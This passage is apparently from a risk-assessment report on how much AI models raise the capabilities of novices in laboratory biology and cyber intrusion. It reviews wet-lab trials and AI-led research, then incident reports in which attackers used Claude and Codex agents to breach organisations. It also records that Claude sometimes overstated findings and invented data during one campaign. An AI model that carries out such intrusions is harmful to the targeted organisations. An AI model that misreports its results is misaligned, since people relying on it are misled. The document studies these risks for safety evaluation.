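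Some of the participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see someone else do the work. As the trial went on, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Alternatively, the people with AI may have used it badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a model might have been able to identify a problem from one. But people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at the cell task.

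Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article from SecureBio, describe three kinds of tacit knowledge that researchers have distinguished:

- *Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down, but that is often missing from written sources or hard to find. A clockmaker may know which fault to suspect first without ever having explained why.
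- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the clockmaker's steady hands.
- *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together, such as a workshop where each person knows what the others will check.

A model can supply weak tacit knowledge if enough of it appears in its training text, or if the model can work it out. It cannot give anyone steady hands, although it may help them practise. A risk argument that relies on novices lacking "tacit knowledge", without specifying which kind, therefore leaves open whether a better model could supply it.

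The trial's results are also some evidence against the view that novices mainly lacked manual skill. The researchers expected the cell task to be hard because people usually learn such work from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI completed it. More than four-fifths of both groups failed the design task, which began with a problem that people could solve at a computer.

### Recounting the failures on the design task

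*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the design task. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's conversations with the models and participants' laboratory notebooks to find out whether people had failed because they could not do the physical work or because they were following a plan that could not succeed.

Of the 77 people in the group with AI, 60 requested materials for the task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, and 12 went on to succeed. Nearly everyone who requested materials therefore seemed to have a workable plan, and most seemed to have failed at the bench.

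But many of the 56 had requested extra materials along with the right ones, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used a correct design in their last attempt. Four of those chose the wrong method for carrying it out, leaving 29 with a plan that could have worked.

| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could work | 56 | 29 |
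| Failed because of the plan | 4 | 31 |
| Failed with a workable plan | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Let d be the share of people with a workable plan and h the share of those people who succeed at the bench. The overall success rate is

P = d × h.

Among the 60 people who requested materials, P is 20% in both counts. It is 0.93 × 0.21 in the original count and 0.48 × 0.41 in the recount. If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and h had stayed the same, the original count implies about 13 successes instead of 12, and the recount implies about 25.

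The figure of 25 is probably too high. People who found the right design may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have reached 41% even with a good plan. If the others had succeeded half as often, the total would have been about 18. The 41% is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 59%.

Classifying people by their last attempt could also exaggerate the number of bad plans. Someone who began with the right design, made a mistake at the bench and then switched to a wrong design would count as a planning failure. Even in the recount, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so the physical work remained a serious obstacle.

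Rodriguez and colleagues attribute some of the bad plans to the models, which often gave wrong advice. The original paper also noted that models frequently made errors on this task, although it counted few of the resulting failures. Poorly written prompts made the advice worse, so the participants probably contributed to some of the errors. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poor prompts much better.

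These counts cover only the group with AI. In the group without it, about 14 of 76 people succeeded, slightly more than in the AI group. We would need the same recount for the group without AI to learn how much wrong advice reduced the uplift. If many of them also had bad plans, the models of 2025 were about as unreliable as novices using a search engine, and better models could now help novices more than a search engine does. If most of them had good plans but failed at the lab work, the models' advice was worse than what people could find for themselves, but something else must have helped the AI group succeed about as often.

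Under the most favourable assumption, that all 60 people had a workable plan and 41% of them succeeded, about 32% of the whole AI group would have completed the design task, around 1.8 times the rate in the group without AI. This estimate covers only the design task, not the whole sequence, which also required people to complete production.

The recount therefore weakens the argument that novices failed the design task mainly because they lacked practical skill. It does not show how novices would do with a 2026 model, because the model's correct answers in a re-test would help novices only if they asked for them, recognised them as correct and used them. Measuring that would require another trial.

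### How long practical skills take to learn

People who regard practical skill as a lasting barrier can accept the recount. They argue, as Olvera does, that better instructions cannot replace practice under a mentor. On that view, correcting the models' mistakes would bring more novices to the lab bench, but most would still fail there.

Jia and colleagues reply that this treats very different skills as one. They arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to acquire.

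| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They agree that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier for novices. But they think many people could learn the skills at the top, because training material is widely available, practice takes only weeks and many procedures still work despite mistakes. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an international biology competition each year.

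Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, so the figures are weak evidence about someone working alone. Active Site's trial is more relevant, and its results give some support to each side. Of the participants who had no teacher or AI, 78% passed the warm-up and 55% completed the cell task, which suggests that novices can learn some practical skills within weeks. Only 6.6% completed all three core tasks. That could mean the harder skills take longer than eight weeks to learn, which fits the table, or that most people would never learn them alone.

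Experts do not seem to judge very accurately how hard laboratory work is for beginners. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 people who predicted the trial's result. The respondents included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Median prediction for all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
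|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were the furthest from the actual result. They may have forgotten how much they once had to learn, as one would expect with tacit knowledge. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, so the difference between the groups of forecasters is uncertain.

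The more important disagreement is over which skills a harmful project would require. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest projects would need only basic skills, so a lack of expert judgement would not prevent them. Someone who expects unfamiliar failures in any long project would disagree, because recovering from those failures takes judgement that novices lack. Active Site's trial cannot settle this. The work was easier than a real project would be, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a real group might have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and people to ask for help.

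A test of AI agents provides some evidence about whether models can supply expert judgement. In *LabBench* (unrelated to the older LAB-Bench question set), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work up to each of 20 points where scientists had to choose the next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best two, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the test's criteria.

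Yet one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge. They seem to have had trouble recognising what mattered, like the ARTEMIS agents that found security weaknesses only after a hint. A person who can give such a hint may therefore get much more from a model than a novice can. However, the scoring criteria come from what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible choice.

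### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics think trials like Active Site's study the wrong people. People with some training know what to ask, can spot a bad answer and may need help with only one part of a project, so they could benefit from a model long before novices do. If so, a trial of novices would show an effect only after the risk from more skilled users had risen.

The trial's researchers suggest that written tests may overstate how useful models are to novices, because experts write the questions in technical language and can recognise a faulty reply. Within the trial, prior experience did not clearly change how much AI helped with the cell task, but the researchers had excluded anyone with much experience, so this result is weak evidence about experts.

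The main argument for studying novices is that there are far more of them. If there were 1,000 novices for every expert, and both were equally likely to attempt something harmful, novices would account for more of the successful attempts unless each expert was at least 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice. This doesn't really answer the critics' objection, which is about timing. A model could help experts first and still create more risk through novices later. Developers would need evidence about both groups to know how the risk was changing.

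Experts are harder to study because they differ so much from one another. One may have three years' experience and another twenty. One solution is to give each expert one task with AI and a similar task without it, then compare that person's two results. Half would use AI first and half would use it second, so that practice would not favour either condition. The difficulty is finding two tasks that are equally hard but different enough that doing one does not teach people how to do the other.

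METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, recommends piloting such studies now. It is particularly interested in whether AI helps teams of experts do novel work. Success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure, and the work would need closer oversight.

### Results that go out of date

AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result therefore reflects a changing mix of models, most of them older than these two. Active Site published it in February 2026, almost six months after the trial, and the recount of the design task came out in November.

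METR accepts that a developer cannot run a long trial before every release, since it may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, with quicker written tests in between, and using the trials to judge how far to trust the written tests. But if each trial took as long to publish as Active Site's, its results would often be close to expiring by the time they appeared, so faster analysis would matter as much as more frequent trials.

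Cost is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR points out that models now beat most written tests within months, after which those tests are much less useful for ruling out risk. Once a team has recruited participants for a trial, adding another model costs relatively little. People who can run a trial are scarcer than money, and this one required a team of four for more than a year.

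The proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a model turns out in a trial to give more help than expected, a company can strengthen the safeguards if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if the model is open-weight. METR therefore wants developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they need them, especially since good safeguards take months to build.

The trial changed some forecasters' estimates of risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the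 median estimate would be 0.7%.

The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND published their recount. Anyone who attributed most of the failures to poor manual skill would have had little reason to expect better models to help. The recount gives some reason to expect a larger improvement, at least on the design task.

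## People and specialist models in ordinary laboratory research

In Active Site's trial, models advised novices who did the work. In several legitimate research projects, the model led the work, and trained scientists, laboratory robots or specialist biology software supplied the abilities it lacked. These projects are relevant to the argument that a model is harmless because it can't do physical work. But most of them measured only what the whole team achieved, so it is hard to tell how much the model, the people or the tools each contributed.

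### Trained scientists carrying out a model's suggestions

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 suggested changes to molecular cloning, a routine way of copying a piece of DNA. Scientists tested the changes and reported the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to suggest further changes. From the same amount of starting DNA, the final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one.

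Cloning has a joining stage, which links pieces of DNA, and a copying stage, in which cells take up the linked DNA and copy it. For the joining stage, GPT-5 proposed 44 variants over five rounds, which led to a 2.6-fold improvement. Most of the gain came from the copying stage, where GPT-5 made 13 suggestions in a single round and was given no results. The scientists kept the best suggestion, which gave a 36-fold improvement.

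At first, the scientists tried each variant only once. Picking the best of many single measurements makes an improvement look larger than it is. If none of the 44 variants were better than the standard procedure, and random error in each measurement had a standard deviation of 50%, the best variant would still appear about twice as good, on average. When the scientists retested the top eight, many of the effects shrank, but one variant from the fifth round still did well. They then repeated the final tests three times and sequenced the copies to check them. They also found that the new joining method did worse without its new ingredients. The improvement was therefore probably real, at least in this laboratory.

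The scientists added little judgement to GPT-5's suggestions. They used fixed prompts and gave no guidance beyond answering clarifying questions. However, people had already chosen the problem, the measure of success and the limits on what GPT-5 could propose. They had picked a procedure with a clear numerical goal, room for improvement and results within a day or two. The scientists also postponed suggestions that needed materials they did not have, and knew how to carry out unfamiliar variations correctly.

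The fixed prompts are good evidence that the ideas came from GPT-5. The 79-fold figure compares the new procedure with the standard one, so it doesn't show what the scientists could have achieved without GPT-5. If they had tried to improve the procedure themselves, with the same 57 attempts, they might have found much of the gain, especially since the largest improvement was simple. To measure GPT-5's contribution, the same staff could test equal numbers of suggestions from GPT-5, human experts and random variation, without knowing the source of each.

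In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), Miles Wang of OpenAI calls the result a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough". OpenAI does not expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

### Replacing the scientists' hands with a robot

The project measured the physical work separately, on a small scale. Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built a robot that follows instructions in plain English. The robot carried out the standard procedure and the best version from the first round, and the researchers compared its results with people's.

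| | People | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the standard procedure | 2.39-fold | 2.13-fold |
| Number of copies, relative to people | 1 | About 0.1 |

The robot was good enough to show which version was better, but it produced only about a tenth as many copies. It could therefore replace people much more easily in comparing GPT-5's ideas than in making the product. The developers had also tuned the robot for this kind of procedure, so the test is weak evidence of how it would do with unfamiliar work.

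In a larger project that automated more of the physical work, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures for making a test protein in six rounds over six months. The best one cost 40% less per gram of protein than the best published method and had a 27% higher yield.

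People mainly prepared supplies and loaded and unloaded the machines, but they also solved problems that GPT-5 could not have solved from its designs alone. Early results varied too much between repeats, so the staff tested and changed some of the supplies. A conventional program rejected designs that the machines could not carry out.

The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round. By then the staff had improved two important ingredients. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Because these changes were made together, only their combined effect is known.

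*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Michael Jewett, who led the team that held the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. It also reports that GPT-5 had suggested the main substitution behind Jewett's savings before it had internet access or Jewett's paper. GPT-5 evidently contributed at least one good idea of its own, but nobody can say how much of the final 40% it would have reached without the paper and the better ingredients. The recipe may also be of limited use for other work. The Decoder reports that when the researchers tried to make twelve other proteins, they could detect only six with a common method.

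### Specialist models in GPT-6's protein designs

Software can also supply expertise. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To design one that attaches to a chosen target, a researcher needs a suitable shape, a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it, and a way to choose which candidates to make. Specialist models trained on biological data already exist for each step.

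In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, each of five targets was bound by at least one design. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how well GPT-6.2, the model tested, would do on a new target.

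GPT-6.2 had designed only the shapes. One specialist model wrote the amino-acid sequences and two others screened the candidates, so the 10.9% is a joint result. Some invented figures show how little it reveals about each contributor. Suppose GPT-6.2 and the sequence model produce 1,000 candidates, 20 of which would bind. If the screening models keep 12 of those and 98 of the others, 11% of the designs sent to the laboratory will bind. If 50 of the 1,000 would bind, and weaker screening keeps 30 of those and 247 of the others, the rate is again 11%. The general formula is

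hit rate = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of candidates that would bind, t is the share of those that pass the screening, and f is the share of the rest that pass. To estimate b, researchers would have to make and test a random sample of the candidates before screening.

A comparison with a specialist designer is only a partial substitute. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model for designing protein shapes. The two figures come from different studies, so differences in targets, screening or laboratory methods could explain some of the gap. A fairer test would use the same targets and give shapes from GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion to the same sequence and screening models.

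OpenAI also tested GPT-6 in place of the sequence model. When GPT-6 wrote new sequences for known structures, 85% of its designs for one target bound, as did 62% for another. When it rewrote the parts of antibodies that attach to a target, 128 of 182 designs in one test and 179 of 272 in another still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9%, but the tasks were probably easier because GPT-6 started from proteins already known to bind. The results are good evidence that GPT-6 can write workable sequences, but they don't show how often its designs would bind if it had to invent both the shape and the sequence.

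The remaining evidence about GPT-6 without specialist help comes from tests on a computer.

| Test | OpenAI's model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a shape around a required feature | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% |
| Predicting how molecules fit together, first set | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% |
| Predicting how molecules fit together, second set | 92% (GPT-6.2) | 60% |
| Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence (0 to 1) | 0.38 (best internal model) | 0.93 |

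On the shape-design test, GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below the specialist model. OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have raised some scores because the structures in the tests were public.

Structure prediction, in the last row, was by far the OpenAI models' weakest area. In the laboratory project, existing software supplied that skill. The specialist model that scored 0.93 was one of the two that had screened GPT-6.2's candidates. Without knowing this, a tester who saw only the score of 0.38 might conclude that the model lacked a skill it needed to design proteins.

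### An agent that runs the specialist models itself

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic had two Claude models choose, install and run open-source specialist models, then select which designs to make. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, including at least one design for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results.

People took no part in individual design decisions, but they had written down much of their expertise in advance. Every agent received about 16,000 words of instructions. About a third was scientific guidance, and the rest covered how to manage a long project, including how to divide up the work, check results and use the computing budget. The researchers revised these management instructions over several trial projects until Claude could work reliably for one or two days. Someone who saw only the finished run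 could easily overlook that preparation.

In the study, when the two Claude models each worked on many targets at once under similar conditions, 26.7% of the designs from Claude Mythos Preview bound, compared with 22.6% of those from Claude Opus 4.8. The margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so chance could explain it. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, with a budget of $10,000 per target instead of about $3,600. This suggests that more computing and attention may have mattered more than the choice between these two models, though the sets of targets differed slightly.

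An open design competition had also used one of the targets, and 9 of its 245 designs bound. Of Claude's 90 designs for that target, 28 bound. That is impressive, but the comparison does not measure uplift over the human entrants, because Claude had a large computing budget and a reference library that included reports on earlier competitions.

Two outside laboratories made the proteins, so nobody at Anthropic had to. Adaptyv, one of the two, says its simple service depends on a complex process of coordinating and checking many instruments and measurements. Trained people had built that skill into the service, so the agent did not need it.

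### Why these results do not transfer directly to misuse

All these projects had skilled, willing helpers with suitable equipment. Someone planning harm would have to find people both able and willing to do the work, and a skilled person who understood the purpose might refuse or report it. A trial with cooperative scientists cannot measure how much protection this gives.

Progress was also unusually easy to measure. Researchers could count copies of DNA, calculate the cost of a protein or test whether a design bound its target, and they could discuss the results openly. When feedback is slow or ambiguous, a model has much less to learn from, and a mistake can go uncorrected for several rounds. GPT-5's cloning project started from a procedure that already worked, so a bad suggestion wasted only one attempt. None of the projects tested whether a model could guide people through a long effort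 to get something working for the first time.

A protein that binds in a laboratory test may do nothing useful in a living body, and OpenAI published no data on the potency or toxicity of its designs. A binding rate therefore cannot be treated as the success rate of a whole medical project, and it is even weaker evidence about a harmful project.

### What a model without hands can contribute

GPT-5 could not do physical work, but its suggestions still led to a physical result in the cloning project. People did the laboratory work, and the procedure improved.

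A defender of the argument could rightly point out that the scientists made this possible, but that means the protection comes from a shortage of capable and willing people. The developer would therefore have to say how much skill the work requires and how hard such people are to find. Having someone to do the physical work is not always enough. Many of Active Site's novices failed at the bench even with a workable plan, whereas Red Queen Bio's scientists could carry out unfamiliar variations well enough to compare them.

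An expert trial of the kind METR recommends could test whether trained scientists need the model's help. The automated projects suggest that such a trial should also keep the budget, tools and number of attempts the same with and without the model.

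## Division of labour between people and AI in recorded intrusions

The laboratory projects had skilled, willing staff and a harmless purpose. Researchers have to rely on reports of discovered intrusions to learn who supplies which skill when the purpose is criminal. The most detailed reports cover a state-linked espionage campaign, a single attacker with apparently little skill, and 832 accounts that Anthropic banned.

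### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a series of intrusions, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and confirms that a handful succeeded. The group had built a framework in which many instances of Claude Code divided the work.

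Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work (the hands-on part of an intrusion) and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and then, according to Anthropic, made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the working time was about 1–14% in both examples.

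Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. Requests that arrive faster than anyone could type are good evidence that software was working without waiting for a person. But these records leave out whatever people did away from Claude, and a one-minute decision counts for little in them even if it determines the next six hours of work.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

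### The dispute over autonomy

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework, which was the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but added that "you still need a human operator". CyberScoop counted at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent the model back to do more.

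Several outside experts thought Anthropic had overstated how autonomous the AI was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa calls the operation "a hybrid model" under human direction. She doubts the 90% figure because it is still hard to link complex stages of an attack without human checks. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considers the attacks trivial but thinks it significant that AI largely coordinated them. The House Committee on Homeland Security called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

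Others objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, pointed out that Anthropic had not said which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no technical traces for defenders to look for. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a harsher critic, Yann LeCun of Meta, who told a US senator worried by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". This accusation about motive does not show that any of Anthropic's figures are wrong.

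Much of the disagreement comes from treating a share of the work as a share of the skill. If a clock's owner spends ten hours restoring it and a clockmaker spends one, the restoration could still fail without the clockmaker's hour. By Anthropic's own account, people built the framework, chose the targets, gave the approvals and did the checking, so its estimate of the AI's share of the work is compatible with the critics' view that skilled people were essential.

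The share of the work does indicate how much labour AI saved. If AI does a share a of the work, one person can do the work of 1 / (1 − a) people, which is five at 80% and ten at 90%. Klein's estimate of ten people matches the top of Anthropic's range. But this leaves out the time spent on the framework. Let F be the hours needed to build it, h the hours one target would take without AI, and N the number of targets. The total human time is

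T = F + N × (1 − a) × h.

As an invented example, suppose F is 1,000 hours, h is 100 hours and a is 0.85. For 30 targets, people would spend 1,450 hours instead of 3,000, saving about half. For 300 targets, they would spend 5,500 hours instead of 30,000, saving more than four-fifths. The skilled work of building a framework is therefore a much smaller obstacle when many operations use the same one.

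That has apparently happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated and that publicly available software now reproduces much of the framework. Such software can pass on specialists' know-how, as the Incalmo toolkit did.

The 2025 campaign is good evidence that AI supplied labour, but weak evidence that it supplied expertise the attackers lacked. The attackers were well resourced, and Klein estimated that a somewhat larger team could have done the same work by hand.

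### One attacker and 14 companies

A case from June 2026 is much better evidence about expertise. The security research group OALABS obtained a working directory that an attacker had left on somebody else's server. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions, which record the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 but also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. Both were at least one generation behind the best models of the time.

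According to Help Net Security, the attacker often gave Claude only a vague instruction, and Claude then found possible weaknesses, wrote the code, confirmed that it had gained access and collected data. The attacker supplied the intent, some general direction and access to the agents, which he got by taking over other people's installations. OALABS concluded that the agent had provided much of the structure and technical execution that the attacker "appeared to lack".

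Nobody tested the man's skill, so his apparent lack of it is an inference. His short prompts are weak evidence of ignorance, since an expert who trusts an agent might write the same ones. His careless mistakes, such as asking Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name, show that he was bad at staying hidden, which is a different skill from breaking into a network. Still, the logs cover so many sessions that OALABS could see who worked out each step, and its reading agrees with RAND's re-test, where the agent needed no security knowledge from its supervisor.

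Breaking in may not have been enough to get him what he wanted. Claude estimated the value of the stolen data, but the logs contain no evidence that he made any money from it. A Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2026) describes a similar case, with logs in which a hacker gives terse commands and an agent replies with technical advice. The hackers later named at least one victim on their leak site, which typically means that a ransom attempt has failed. An agent can therefore supply the skill for an intrusion without the larger criminal project succeeding.

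Other evidence suggests that the person's skill matters more against harder targets. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) summarises an Amazon investigation of an attacker who used AI to repeat routine methods on a very large scale but showed limited ability against well-defended systems.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Its researchers studied logs that people had left behind. Novices produced working malware, but it had limited functions and they could do little to improve it, while advanced users built sophisticated systems.

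In one of Talos's cases, an operator who knew bulk email well but was a much weaker programmer had AI build and run an entire mailing system. When the system reported that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, he recognised that this was implausible. Someone who knew nothing about email might have believed it. He regularly caught such errors and made the AI investigate its own earlier work.

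The 14 breaches and Talos's conclusion are compatible if the 14 companies were relatively easy targets. The published accounts do not settle this.

### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. On average, the least skilled people used about 16 different techniques and the most skilled used about 20.

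Investigators used to take a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer version of the analysis, finds that it now indicates little. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, and the correlation between that score and the number of techniques was only 0.27. The correlation between the attacker's technical skill and the rest of the score was 0.28. Each measure therefore accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation in risk.

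The figures of 16 and 20 techniques cover only the work people delegated to Claude, so a skilled attacker who did part of the work by hand or with another model would seem to use fewer techniques than they actually used. These results therefore do not show that skill has stopped mattering.

Anthropic considers the scaffold that attackers build around a model a more durable sign of risk. Its main example is the 2025 espionage group, which received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages in sequence with little human input. Using an agent was not in itself a sign of higher risk, because 80% of the people in the study used Claude Code, and those who used only the chat interface had similar scores.

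The argument about scaffolds is plausible, but it rests mainly on this one group. Guru and colleagues present it partly as a forecast of what will distinguish dangerous attackers once more people use AI for the same techniques. In their data, the best single indicator was whether someone used Claude to move through a network they had already entered. The 54 accounts that did so scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The score also includes the model's contribution to the harm, so attackers whose scaffold lets the model do more will tend to score higher by definition. A stronger test would rate the scaffolds of all 832 accounts and check whether those ratings predict the damage done.

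Guru and colleagues calculate risk by adding scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact, which is also relevant to component-based arguments. A traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose an account scores 0.9 out of 1 on attacker profile and model contribution, but 0 on impact because investigators have found no victim. The average of the three scores is 0.6, whereas their product is 0.

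They chose to add the factors rather than multiply them because a missing factor may only be unknown, or may not have appeared yet. Someone with malicious intent and working software deserves attention even if no victim has come to light. They acknowledge that the score therefore does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Multiplying the factors is better for predicting that, as long as the missing factor stays missing.

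The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves.

### Labour and expertise

| | Espionage campaign | 14-company case | 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by people | Framework, targets, approvals, checking | Intent, vague instructions, access to agents | Varied widely |
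| Supplied by AI | Most of the hands-on labour | Labour and apparently most of the expertise | Help with a median of 16 techniques, most often writing malicious software |
| Source of the evidence | Anthropic's records of Claude use | Logs the attacker left behind | Anthropic's summaries of account activity |
| Known outcome | A handful of successes among about 30 targets | At least 14 breaches, no proof of profit | Risk scores, no success rates |

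A component-based argument that relies on attackers lacking expertise is vulnerable mainly to cases like the 14-company one. If the attacker was as unskilled as he seemed, that one case refutes the claim that such people could not breach even one company with the models of that period.

Extra labour can also undermine the argument, because it allows more attempts. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that one hacker's agents tried to enter more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and breached about 100 companies. The hacker did no further work after starting the agents. The model fees were about $5,000, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. About eleven in twelve attempts failed, but attempts were so cheap that this failure rate does little to protect companies as a group.

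In most of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But in one set of extortion cases, the operators often seem not to have understood the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. The espionage group of 2025 had kept people to check such details.

### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Many of these cases came to light because of a mistake. The attacker in the OALABS case ran his agents on a machine he did not control. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes an operation that achieved at least three breaches and became known only because the AI exposed its own working files. Collections of logs from such cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. If one in ten of 100 skilled attackers and half of 100 unskilled attackers left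 logs behind, researchers would find 10 skilled attackers and 50 unskilled ones.

Failed attempts can also go unrecorded, since a novice who gives up after an afternoon may leave nothing that anyone notices. One low-skilled person's 14 breaches therefore don't show what share of novices who try succeed, which could be half or one in a thousand. Anthropic's records have a further gap because the company sees only what people do with Claude.

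Incident reports also lack a comparison group, so they cannot measure uplift. In its 2026 report, Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but this requires estimating what would have happened without AI. Mitrokotsa thinks existing scripts and frameworks could have made the espionage group similarly efficient. The attacker in the 14-company case would probably have achieved much less without an agent, though he might have managed something with other people's tools. A randomised trial such as RAND's can measure the difference AI makes, but only on practice systems.

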